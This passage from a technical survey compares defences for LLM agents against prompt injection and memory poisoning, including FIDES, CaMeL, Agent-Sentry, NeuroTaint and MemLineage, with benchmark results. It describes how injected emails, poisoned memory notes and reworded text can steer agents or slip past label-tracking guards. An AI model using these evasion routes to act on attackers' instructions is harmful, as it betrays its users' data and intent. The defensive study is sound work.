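Costa and colleagues tested FIDES against their basic planner on AgentDojo, averaging over five runs. Under their policies, tools such as payments and file deletion ran only when the call had the label T. The agent could also send most messages from an untrusted context, but only if every recipient was allowed to read the content and it contained no untrusted link. The table gives the share of tasks completed with policy checks on and no attack present.

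| Environment | Basic planner, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic planner, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model (the paper's summary gives these gains as "8%" and "16%"). Travel is the exception, because the policy already lets the basic planner use many travel tools after an untrusted read, while FIDES also has to handle variables. With GPT-4o, the planning model sometimes confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have.

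The summary also reports a reduction in task completion of only 6.3% from the hiding mechanisms when policy checks are off, but that figure is for o1. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic planner. For someone deciding whether to protect an existing agent, the relevant comparison is between FIDES with checks and a basic planner with no protection. Average completion fell from about 84% to 50% with GPT-4o, and from 84% to 61% with o1.

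With policy checks on, no attack broke the policy under FIDES either. With checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against the basic planner. Without the checks, FIDES's planning model was free to inspect untrusted variables and act on them. A planner that could pass variables along but not inspect them allowed no successful attacks, even without checks. Hiding untrusted data therefore prevents most of the attacks in this benchmark, and the policy check is needed to stop the rest.

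These results only partly test the full design. The policy for consequential actions checked only the label of the call, not the labels of its arguments. In the changed version of the example trace, where the recipient comes from the email, this policy would have let the report go to the attacker because the decision to send it was trusted. The tested version of FIDES also left out constrained decoding, so the experiments didn't measure how well typed answers work.

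Some completed tasks also depended on lucky guesses. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planning model could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as a success.

Peters-Gill and colleagues summarise the original AgentDojo results as showing that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences: filtering the agent's tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. They describe the loss of completed tasks as comparatively modest. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in the 2025 studies of CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%.

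### Results with newer models

Kolluri and colleagues reran FIDES with more recent models, including GPT-5 (2025), and found the same pattern. With no human approvals allowed, the GPT-5 agent completed 43.4% of AgentDojo's tasks with a context label alone and 57.1% with FIDES. This isn't an independent replication, because several of the researchers also built FIDES.

Prudentia, an extension of FIDES, reached 72.7%. It gives the planning model the labels and policies, and requires it to justify each inspection and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. Much of FIDES's remaining loss therefore seems to come from unnecessary inspections rather than the policy itself. FIDES also did not always reduce interruptions. When people could approve blocked calls, the GPT-5 agent needed 41.3 approvals in total with FIDES, 40.4 with a context label and 7.3 with Prudentia.

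Prudentia did even better on WASP, the benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where it replaced other users' posts with variables. With all four models tested, it needed no approvals and no attacks succeeded. The tasks suit this design because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading what other people wrote. Because injected text often distracted the unprotected agent, Prudentia also completed more tasks than that agent on both sites with three of the models, and at least as many on each site with the fourth.

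On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the extra steps made FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as the basic planner with labels, depending on the environment. Its highest average cost was about 3.3 US cents per task. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

Tests of CaMeL in 2026 give different results for how much usefulness it gives up. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL's released code, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. With SecureClaw, a rival defence that keeps the ordinary agent loop, the agent completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had an interest in the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it in their test, so CaMeL might do better in its intended setting.

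Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped develop the original CaMeL, tested it in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised agents. On 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL guard lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. This fits the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 in the FIDES tests, as stronger planning models are better at working with data they can't read.

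The same researchers adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attack cases with each model. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Those that still succeeded with CaMeL all involved text that one agent passed to another as an instruction. The researchers used no policies on arguments, so the experiment tested whether attackers can change the plan, not whether they can redirect a message within it.

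The newest models had little need of CaMeL in this test. Without it, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases against Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large red-teaming study. But AgentDojo's fixed attacks can no longer show much benefit from separation on such models, although the tasks lost to it are still easy to measure. The case for separation now depends mainly on its guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

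### Microsoft's experimental release

In May 2026, Microsoft released a version of FIDES in Agent Framework that developers can add to the agents they build. Once a developer turns on the security feature, the framework by default replaces every untrusted tool result with a variable name and sends any work on the content to a quarantined model without tools, which in Microsoft's example is the small model GPT-4o mini. Developers can turn off hiding and rely only on the context label and policy checks, which is simpler to debug and avoids the cost of a second model.

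Each tool can have its own policy settings. These can block a tool that writes files from running in an untrusted context, or block a tool that posts public comments once the agent has read private data.

By default, the framework treats data from unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label a web-fetching tool gets no protection from the pages it returns. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. It is also considering letting labels weaken when the conversation is compacted, which would be unsafe if the summary still contained an attacker's instruction. The quarantined model can currently answer only one request at a time, with no follow-up, so long or unclear documents may be hard to process.

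This release is a limited counterexample to the claim that no mainstream agent software separates planning from untrusted text. The feature is experimental and optional, and Agent Framework is a toolkit for developers rather than an assistant that people use directly. GitHub Copilot CLI is a finished product, but its experimental setting tracks only a context label.

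## Estimating derivation from text matches, meaning and influence

Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model requires building the agent around variables and a second model. A developer can instead leave the agent unchanged, let the planning model read everything, and have the guard estimate which parts of the context led to each call. An accurate estimate lets the guard allow legitimate calls that session taint would block, but an error can let an attacker's action pass as the user's own.

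*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through a language model as a still-open problem. A guard that does not follow the join rule therefore relies on indirect evidence. It can look for matching text, compare meanings, ask the agent where it got each argument, or check what the model produces when part of the context is removed.

### Matching copied text

The simplest guards search a tool call for text that the agent has read earlier. zeptoclaw, a small personal AI assistant with published source code, does this in three steps:

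1. After a tool runs, the guard labels the output as external if it came from one of three built-in web tools, or from any add-on tool that the user hasn't listed as trusted. It adds a "secret" label if the output contains one of nine prefixes that are typical of access keys and tokens.
2. The guard stores the first 200 bytes of each labelled output. For secrets, it searches the whole output and stores each prefix with up to 20 bytes of what follows.
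3. Before a sink runs, the guard writes the call's arguments out as one string in JSON, a text format for structured data. It blocks the call if that string contains a stored excerpt in full.

Only four tools count as sinks: the shell, two web tools and outgoing messages. The guard can block a call to any of them if it matches a secret, but a match with external content can block only shell calls. Blocking is the default, though a user can have the guard log a warning instead.

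This rule works when a tool returns something short and the agent passes all of it on. In the project's tests, for example, a web page consists of one command, which the agent sends to the shell. If the page is longer than 200 bytes, the agent can copy a command from the middle of it without a match, because the guard looks for the whole opening excerpt. Even an exact copy never matches if the excerpt contains a line break, because JSON writes the line break as two ordinary characters.

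The rule can also block harmless calls, because it sets no minimum length for stored excerpts. If an add-on tool returns only the number 5, the guard will block every later shell command that contains a 5, because it never deletes an excerpt. The developers excluded empty outputs, which would otherwise match every call.

A better matcher would reverse the check and look for each argument in the untrusted text. This would catch an address copied from the middle of a long email. It would still miss paraphrases and translations, which can keep the meaning while changing nearly every word, and re-encodings, which can change every character. Short strings can also match by coincidence, since a date, a first name or the word "yes" may appear in both an email and a call. Requiring a minimum length prevents some of these false blocks, but the guard then misses short values that matter, such as a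 four-digit code.

### Asking the agent for its sources

When a value appears in two places, text matching cannot determine which one the model used. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) has the agent report the source itself. Its guard adds two required fields to every argument of every tool. In the first, the agent lists the earlier tool calls that supplied the value, or names the user's request. In the second, it states whether it copied, derived or made up the value. The guard removes both fields before the tool runs.

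The guard combines these reports into a provenance graph, in which the user's request and each tool call are points and each arrow shows which source supplied an argument. If the user asks the agent to send a file to an address given in the request, one arrow runs from the request to the recipient argument and another from the call that read the file to the attachment argument.

The same model fills in these fields and reads the attacker's text, so the guard does not rely on the reports alone. It searches the raw text of every earlier untrusted result for each value of at least three characters, whatever source the agent named. It also treats a source it cannot find in the graph as hostile. These checks work for copied values, but if the agent reports that it derived a value from a trusted file, the guard has no exact text to look for. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the guard still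 depends partly on the agent reporting its sources accurately.

The decision then passes through up to three layers:

- A classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 features of the graph, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources and the order of earlier calls. It allows the call below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upward, and otherwise passes it on. A version based on hand-written rules can replace the classifier.
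- An allowlist holds recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier legitimate runs. The guard allows a call if its values are on the list or verifiably come from a trusted source.
- A language model compares the remaining calls with the user's request and makes the final decision.

One of the test cases shows why a list of approved addresses isn't enough. In some tasks the user asks the agent to email a colleague called Lily, while in others an injection tries to get the agent to email her. The list would either let the attack through or block the legitimate tasks, depending on whether it includes Lily. Agent-Sentry can distinguish the tasks by whether her address came from the user's request or from untrusted text.

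Sequeira and colleagues tested the guard on replays of recorded runs. Some runs came from AgentDojo and from AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. The researchers also generated a larger set, Agent-Sentry Bench, with 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks.

| How the guard was fitted and tested | Classifier: harmless runs allowed / attacks blocked | Rules: harmless runs allowed / attacks blocked |
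|---|---|---|
| On separate parts of Agent-Sentry Bench | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| Fitted on Agent-Sentry Bench, tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| On separate parts of AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
| On the same AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs | Not tested | 95.1% / 94.3% |

The paper's summary gives the results from the last row, where the guard had already processed every run in the test. The second row better indicates how the guard would perform in a new deployment, and in that row the classifier blocked more than a third of harmless runs. Sequeira and colleagues attribute this partly to the tasks. Most requests in their own benchmark include at least one important value, such as the account to pay, whereas many AgentDojo requests require the agent to get every such value from a file or an email. The first layers can't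 easily distinguish that kind of delegation from an injection.

The guard allowed far more work than CaMeL, which completed 31.0% of the harmless AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks in the same comparison while blocking 99.3% of attacks. It needed its language model to decide only 3.1% of actions in the first test. But replayed runs show only which calls the guard would block, not whether an agent would recover from a refusal. The attackers also did not adapt to the guard. Sequeira and colleagues varied the wording of the injections, and the guard blocked 91–92% each time, but no attacker tried to corrupt the agent's reports about its sources.

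Sequeira and colleagues also base the design on the premise that an injected action always has at least one argument from an untrusted source. This premise fails under control influence, as with the deletion at e12 in the example trace, whose only argument is a trusted path. The guard might still block the deletion if deletions like it rarely follow the earlier calls in legitimate runs, but it would then be judging by how common the sequence of calls is, not by where the data came from.

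A forged document causes a different problem, because the final layer looks for commands and claims of authority in the passage that supplied a value. If a fake invoice looks normal and has the attacker's account number in the usual place, that passage contains neither. Sequeira and colleagues say the final layer's check will not reliably stop the payment.

### Generating the call again from less context

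A guard can get stronger evidence by changing what the model reads. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. As Costa and colleagues summarise it, the method identifies the messages that influence a response, then has the model write the response again from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the original but can have a less restrictive label.

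Suppose the context contains messages m₁ to mₙ with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The cautious rule gives the response the label ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ. If a smaller set of messages S is enough for the task, the guard generates a new response from S and joins only the labels of the messages in S. If every message in S is trusted, the new response is trusted too, even though the agent has read untrusted mail during the session.

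The new label is justified because the guard generates the call a second time. If the guard only scored each message's influence on the original response, it might estimate that an email contributed almost nothing to a deletion, relabel the call as trusted, and let it run. But the model had read the email when it chose to delete the folder, so a wrong score would let an attack through. If the guard instead generates the call again without the email, the email's text cannot shape the new call, though a wrong estimate may make that call less useful.

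The separation has two gaps. The analysis that selects the messages has processed the untrusted text, so an attacker might still influence which trusted messages it keeps, for instance by making it omit the user's later correction to a request. The guard also has to exclude any earlier responses that drew on the untrusted text, such as a summary of the email.

*RTBAS* (2025) applies a similar idea to tool-using agents. Before a tool call or response, a screener selects the regions of the history that matter for it. In one version the screener is a second language model, and in the other it is a neural network trained to estimate each region's influence from the main model's attention, the internal weights that control how strongly one token draws on another. RTBAS also uses selective masking, which hides some regions of the history from the model and makes the method closer to regeneration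 than to scoring.

The RTBAS evaluation compared the system with an "oracle" that makes ideal decisions. In all but one task, both ran the same calls without asking the user. RTBAS also protected confidential data equally well. This suggests that a screener can usually find the relevant parts of a short history. However, an attacker can try to make untrusted text look relevant, and if the screener keeps that text, the response has to keep the untrusted label.

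*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones that record how much information an output carries about each input. Graded labels would suit secrets, since leaking one digit of a password is less serious than leaking all of it. They help less with inputs that steer the agent's actions, because one bit of information can determine whether the agent deletes a folder.

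### Comparing meaning

Text can lose its label through rewording alone. Wu and Gong (2026) call this semantic laundering in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*. In their example, a research department is working on a secret project called Titan. An agent writes "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication", a second version refers to a "flagship project", and a third says only "Improved login security". A tracker that searches for the project's name finds nothing in the last version, although it describes the same work and nobody is trying to hide anything.

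Wu and Gong write the loss of labels as T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t), where t is a text, φ is the rewording and T gives the set of labels. They recommend attaching labels to the origin of the data and carrying them through every rewording. This prevents the loss but brings back label creep, since a text keeps its labels even when nothing from the labelled source remains in it. A guard that compares meanings is meant to avoid both label loss and label creep.

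NeuroTaint, the system that *Ghost in the Agent* presents, makes this comparison on the logs of finished runs. It stores a graph of what the agent read, remembered and did, and keeps the graph when a session ends so that it can connect a stored note to a later action. When it reaches a sink in the log, it looks for traces of each untrusted source in the call, starting with the cheapest check:

1. **A marker.** NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to the source's text where it can, and checks whether the string turns up in the call.
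2. **Shared text.** It finds the longest sequence that the source and an argument have in common and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
3. **Similar meaning.** A small model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. NeuroTaint usually counts a similarity of at least 0.60 as a match, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.
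4. **Similar parts.** It repeats the comparison for short sections of the source, because one relevant paragraph has little effect on the embedding of a long page.

Similar meaning does not prove a common origin. Two weather reports for the same city may have nearly the same embedding even if neither writer has read the other's. An agent that researches a subject and then writes about it will often produce text that resembles a page it read but didn't use.

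Comparing meaning is better suited to checking whether a message reveals a secret. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for this purpose called FLOWSEAL. Ordinary code labels private records by owner, tracks those labels, and intercepts every call that writes or shares data. When the code must determine whether an output reveals a record, it calls a separate language model to compare the proposed output with the protected records. This model does not receive the conversation, so an outsider cannot use the conversation to make it classify the disclosure as harmless.

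Text matching would miss some of the leaks in Shim and colleagues' tests. In one attack, an outsider asks the agent to tidy a shared page that mixes real private facts with invented ones. The outsider can tell which facts are real from the entries the agent refuses to delete, even though the agent has written nothing. On a live agent with Gmail and the note-taking service Notion, this attack revealed 34.7% of the private items under an earlier defence and none under FLOWSEAL. Across all their tests, Shim and colleagues report that 0–3.3% of items leaked under FLOWSEAL and that the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative.

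These tests exclude prompt injection, so they don't show whether FLOWSEAL would keep a stranger's email from steering an agent. Comparing content also wouldn't detect control influence, as in the deletion at e12.

### Asking whether the call would have happened anyway

For cases like the deletion, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual test, which it runs only if none of the text checks has found a match. It replaces one untrusted result in the log with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found." It then prompts a language model to compare both versions of the log and judge whether the agent would still have made the call without that result. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

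The judging model only predicts how the agent would behave, without generating the call again. The confidence score it gives with its answer is its own estimate, which nobody has checked against outcomes. The model also reads the attacker's text in the original log, so that text might influence its verdict.

The test can fail even if the judge predicts perfectly, because NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time. If an email and a web page each gave the agent enough reason to delete a folder, the deletion would still happen if either one were replaced, so both would appear harmless. The email would also appear harmless if the agent had summarised it and the summary stayed in the log. A more thorough test would remove groups of sources along with everything derived from them, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of sources.

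The graph also has to contain every event that could have influenced the agent, including the guard's refusals. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that a refusal can carry information that an ordinary provenance graph omits.

### TaintBench and the comparison with FIDES

NeuroTaint's developers tested it on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sink. In the other half, a source and a sink appear but are unconnected. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini and ran each scenario five times. A flow counted as found if the tracker reported it in at least three runs. The developers compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES.

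| Measure | NeuroTaint | FIDES version |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Recall (share of real flows found) | 93.5% | 54.0% |
| F1 (combined score, 1 is perfect) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

NeuroTaint found all 75 flows that left a marker, copied text or a matching section, 75 of the 85 that depended on overall meaning, and 37 of the 40 that worked through control influence. Of the 200 unconnected scenarios, it wrongly flagged all 14 in which the agent's output was merely on the same subject as an untrusted source, but only 2 of the other 186.

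The comparison is not a fair test of FIDES as a defence. FIDES blocks calls while the agent is running and prevents many flows by hiding untrusted data, whereas NeuroTaint examines logs afterwards. The benchmark scores how correctly a system describes completed flows, so FIDES gets no credit for preventing them, and its deliberately cautious blocks count as errors.

The version in the test was also much simpler than the system Costa and colleagues describe. It mainly checked whether a known path led from a source tool to a sink tool, and it missed 23 of the 40 cases of control influence. The full system's context label would catch such cases within one session if the source had the right label. The test version raised no alarms on four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it was poorly connected to those frameworks. Without them, its recall would be 67.5%.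 Another 25 misses involved flows between sessions or agents, which a tracker can follow only if labels are stored.

NeuroTaint raised its threshold for similarity in meaning from 0.60 to 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If this term refers to the scenarios without a flow, the tracker needed a closer match to raise an alarm in the cases where any alarm would be false, and that information would not be available in a real deployment. The two systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, though those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than data flow.

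The scores do support the narrower claim that, with a complete log, text comparisons and counterfactual questions can identify which source led to which action much better than a check for a path between two tools. This would help someone investigating an incident. Using the same estimates to block calls would be harder, because legitimate calls far outnumber attacks in ordinary use. At TaintBench's false alarm rate of 8%, a guard would wrongly stop 80 of every 1,000 legitimate calls. The rate could be higher for a research agent, which constantly writes about subjects it has just read about.

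Having a model review the flagged scenarios can remove many of these errors. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. It judged whether each action was unsafe, which is closer to what a guard needs to decide. But the review requires another model call, and the reviewer has to read material that an attacker may have written.

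### The example trace under each estimate

The methods give different results on the three sink calls in the example trace. The table shows the results expected from each method's design, since nobody has run the methods on this session.

| Method | e10: report to Ana | e11: report to copied address | e12: folder deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeptoclaw's rule | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search for each argument in untrusted text | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
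| Agent-Sentry | Allowed | Probably blocked | Uncertain |
| Generating the call again from trusted messages | Allowed | Not requested | Not requested |
| NeuroTaint, after the run | Probably cleared | Flagged | Probably flagged |

zeptoclaw misses e11 for two reasons. It checks outgoing messages only for secrets, and the call repeats one address from the email and not its opening 200 bytes. A guard that searches the email for each argument finds the address and blocks the call. It allows e10 as long as the email doesn't mention Ana's address, but a stranger who had copied Ana into the email would cause a false block. Neither form of text matching can stop e12, because the folder's path comes from a trusted file.

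Agent-Sentry should detect at e11 that the recipient came from the email, not the user. At e12, the result depends on whether a deletion at that point looks unusual compared with earlier runs. If the first layer passes the call on, the final layer can compare it with the user's request, which did not include deleting a folder.

Regenerating each call from trusted messages gives the right result for all three, if the guard also leaves out the summary from e3. The guard has to start regenerating calls right after the email arrives, because a clean context at e10 would come too late for the edits at e5–e9. Each step may then need a second model call, which could double the cost of a long session.

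NeuroTaint can catch e12 with its counterfactual test if the judge concludes that the agent would not have deleted the folder without the email. To clear e10, it has to run the same kind of test on both the email and the web page, because text matching can't decide the case. Much of the extra work therefore goes into checking legitimate calls. If the web page and the report cover the same subject, the comparison of meaning may flag e10 by mistake before the judge is consulted. Because NeuroTaint works from the finished log, it would warn about e12 only after the agent had deleted the folder.

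## Carrying labels across sessions through memory, files and other agents

Many agents save notes that later sessions load, so text from a stranger's email can return in a session that never opened the email. If the guard discards its labels when a session ends, as FIDES does, it treats the note as trusted in the later session. To prevent this, the guard has to store a label with every note, file or message that carries untrusted content.

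### One note in two sessions

Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to read a caterer's email and remember the delivery day. The agent saves the note "The caterer delivers on Thursdays". On Friday, in a new session, the user asks the agent to tell Ana the delivery day, and the agent loads the note and emails her. The caterer is honest, so a good guard allows the message.

All three designs record the untrusted read on Monday. Session taint marks the session, windowed taint stores the time or event number of the read, and data-derivation tracking labels the note U. The table shows what happens on Friday.

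| Design | Labels not stored | Labels stored |
|---|---|---|
| Session taint | The session is trusted, so the guard allows the message | Loading the note makes the session untrusted, so the guard blocks the message |
| Windowed taint | The window contains no untrusted read, so the guard allows the message | The guard blocks the message if loading the note counts as a new read, and allows it if Monday's read has expired |
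| Data-derivation tracking | The call, recipient and body are all T, so the guard allows the message | The call and recipient are T and the body is U, so a policy that accepts an untrusted body allows the message |

Without stored labels, all three guards decide correctly, but they would make the same decision if an attacker had sent the email and the note contained an instruction.

Storing labels prevents that missed flow but can cause a false block, as it does here under session taint. Under windowed taint, keeping Monday's date makes little sense, because the note has only just entered the model's context on Friday. Data-derivation tracking gets the best result only if the planning model receives a variable name instead of the note. Otherwise, it falls back on session taint.

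Memory systems usually put stored text into the model's context. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, point out that it often goes into the system prompt, which models trust more than tool results. A stored instruction can therefore get past defences that inspect only tool results.

### A provable policy for shared memory

Das and colleagues extend session taint to memory with four rules:

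1. A session becomes untrusted when the agent calls a tool that reads outside content, or retrieves an untrusted memory entry.
2. It then stays untrusted until it ends.
3. Each entry that the agent writes permanently takes the session's label at that moment.
4. The guard blocks every sink while the session is untrusted.

(The paper writes T for "tainted" and U for "untainted", the reverse of Costa and colleagues' notation.)

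The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an attacker's email leads the agent to save an entry that later causes it to send private data in another session. By rule 4, the later session must have been trusted when the agent sent the data. But the agent wrote the entry after reading the email, so rules 1 to 3 gave the entry an untrusted label. The entry can influence the later session only if the agent retrieves it, and by rule 1 retrieving it makes that session untrusted, so the guard would have blocked the message. The argument extends to longer chains because any notes the agent writes in a session after retrieving the entry also get an untrusted label.

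Das and colleagues assume in their proof that labels spread completely. They exclude hidden channels through tool arguments and cases in which an agent saves untrusted content under a trusted label. They also assume that the attacker can only send email and can't write directly to the memory store.

Labeling new entries is not enough when a memory store also revises old ones. Mem0, one of the memory systems in the benchmark, compares new facts with existing ones and resolves contradictions. If an untrusted fact caused the store to delete a trusted one, later sessions would lack the trusted fact without retrieving anything labeled untrusted. To cover this case, the guard would also need to control updates and deletions.

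### What Trojan Hippo Bench measured

The benchmark simulates an email assistant. In each attack, the agent reads one malicious email, then completes 100 harmless sessions before the user mentions something private, such as their income or health. The attack succeeds if the agent emails all the personal details in the user's message to the attacker. Das and colleagues used an automated search to adapt the malicious emails to each memory system and defence, then tested them on new cases. Each figure is based on 60 runs.

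The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026. Task success is averaged over seven kinds of harmless tasks.

| Memory system | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, policy | Task success, no defence | Task success, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list of notes | 85% | 0% | 74% | 51% |
| Mem0, which extracts facts | 80% | 0% | 94% | 65% |
| Search over pieces of old conversations | 85% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
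| Most recent conversation history | 100% | 0% | 86% | 57% |

Without a defense, attack success rates with GPT-5-mini ranged from 15% to 85%, and the policy again reduced them to zero. The zeros follow from the policy's rules, so they mainly confirm that the researchers implemented it correctly. The undefended rates are less certain, because results varied widely when the researchers reordered the harmless sessions. Even so, the attacks often worked after 100 sessions, by which time any taint window of ordinary length would have closed.

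The policy left most kinds of task largely unaffected, but two that involve reading the inbox and then sending a reply fell to zero. An assistant used mainly to answer email would lose far more than the average. The benchmark may also understate the loss, because a third kind of task requires reading the inbox and replying, but Das and colleagues don't report it among those that fell to zero.

A designer can avoid storing untrusted labels by saving nothing after an untrusted read. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this reduced attack success to between 0% and 5%, with average task success about the same as under the provable policy. The agent could still reply to email, but it couldn't later recall anything from a session where it had opened the inbox. The rule also doesn't stop an attack that takes effect in the same session in which the agent reads the email.

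### Labels for sessions and for individual entries

The provable policy gives each entry its own label but copies that label from the session. Suppose the user mentions being vegetarian after the agent has opened the caterer's email. The note about the user's diet is then labeled untrusted, even though the fact came from the user, and every later session that loads the note loses access to sinks.

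Untrusted labels can spread quickly this way. The conversation search in the benchmark retrieves eight pieces of stored text for each user message. If a share p of the stored pieces is untrusted, the label creep formula gives the chance of retrieving at least one of them as 1 − (1 − p)^8, which is 34% when 5% of the pieces are untrusted and 57% when 10% are. An explicit list of notes is worse because the agent loads the whole list in each session, so a single untrusted note makes every later session untrusted until someone removes it.

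*AgentKernel* describes session labels as sound but unusable and proposes labeling individual memory items instead. The proposed system tags each piece of input by origin, with separate levels for the system, the user, tools, external content and content that a filter has flagged. The tags stay with the information when the agent saves it, and a memory gateway checks them before returning an item.

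This would keep the note about the user's diet trusted, but only if the software divides the input correctly. The conversation search in *Trojan Hippo Bench* splits text into 512-character pieces, so one piece could contain the end of a user's message and the start of an email. If the software labelled that piece as the user's, the guard would trust a stranger's words. A session label avoids this error because it covers everything the agent saves after it reads the email.

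Notes that the model writes itself have no such boundaries. The guard must either apply the join rule, which gives the note the whole session's label, or estimate which source influenced the note.

*AgentKernel* supports its case with an architecture and a security analysis, but no formal verification or experiment comparing the two kinds of label. A useful test would run the same agent through several simulated weeks of work under each scheme and count completed tasks and requests for approval. It should also count labels that were too low, which requires knowing the true origin of every saved item. The test should include forwarded emails and pages with comments, where boundaries are easy to get wrong, and an attacker who tries to blur those boundaries. If session labels added only a few requests for approval, "unusable" would be too strong. If attackers could often get their text saved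 as trusted, item labels would need a more cautious default.

### Storing an entry's ancestry

*MemLineage* goes further and records which earlier entries each new one came from. When the agent saves an entry, the store lists as parents the entries that were in the model's context. Each parent p of a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much it influenced c. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content, so a higher number means less trust. The new entry takes the highest level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

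trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

If every parent has a weight of 1, this is the join rule applied to single entries. A second language model can instead estimate the weights, so that an entry isn't marked as untrusted because of a parent that had little influence on it. But one underestimate anywhere in a chain of summaries can break the link to the original source.

In the paper's example, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each summary. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label remains through four summaries and disappears at the fifth, when the weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. By default, an entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted, so the guard would then allow an action based on it. Raising the threshold makes the label disappear sooner.

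In MemLineage, the writer also signs each entry, including its label and list of parents, with a private key. If someone later changes the label from untrusted to trusted, the signature no longer matches and the store drops the entry at retrieval. NeuroTaint also tracks influence across sessions, but according to *MemLineage*, it doesn't protect its labels with cryptography.

A signature proves that the holder of a particular key wrote an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true or harmless, or that the label was correct. If the agent summarises an attacker's document and signs the summary, the signature is valid even if the summary contains the attacker's instruction.

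In a scripted test with no defence, all three kinds of memory attack succeeded. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which an unregistered writer had planted an entry. They failed against poisoned entries that the agent had saved itself and against an instruction that survived a summary. MemLineage stopped all three. The script fixed the behaviour of both the attacker and the model, so the test checks the mechanism and doesn't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The test also gave every parent a weight of 1, so it doesn't show whether estimated weights are reliable.

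Tests with live models were small. In one, the agent summarised an external document in the first session and loaded the summary in the second. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. Neither made it with MemLineage, but the confidence intervals with and without MemLineage overlap for both models. A third model, GPT-5.2, never made the call, even without a defence.

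Checking a signed entry takes about 0.08 milliseconds and writing one about 0.2, which is negligible beside a call to a language model.

#### Mixed trusted and untrusted memories

*MemLineage* offers some evidence for finer labels. Its guard can restrict which sources supply each argument of a call. For example, it can allow a payment's recipient to come from a trusted bill even if an untrusted note is also in the context. If the agent takes the recipient from the note, the guard can replace it with the one from the bill.

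In 13 constructed cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a rule that blocked every sensitive call from an untrusted context prevented all the intended actions. Rules for individual arguments allowed nine of those actions to complete and kept the attacker's values out of all 13 cases. However, the test supplied the correct source labels, which a real deployment would have to produce itself.

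Rules that check a tool call's arguments can also miss the influence of untrusted data on whether the agent makes the call. For example, an untrusted note might prompt the agent to pay a genuine bill a second time, with the right recipient and amount.

The ancestry record can also be incomplete. If the agent saves a note without declaring its parent, and no recorded retrieval came before it, the default settings treat the note as trusted. A stricter setting fixes this by refusing sensitive actions based on notes without parents, but it also blocks legitimate reminders that the user saved directly, unless the user confirms them again.

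### Files and the programs that use them

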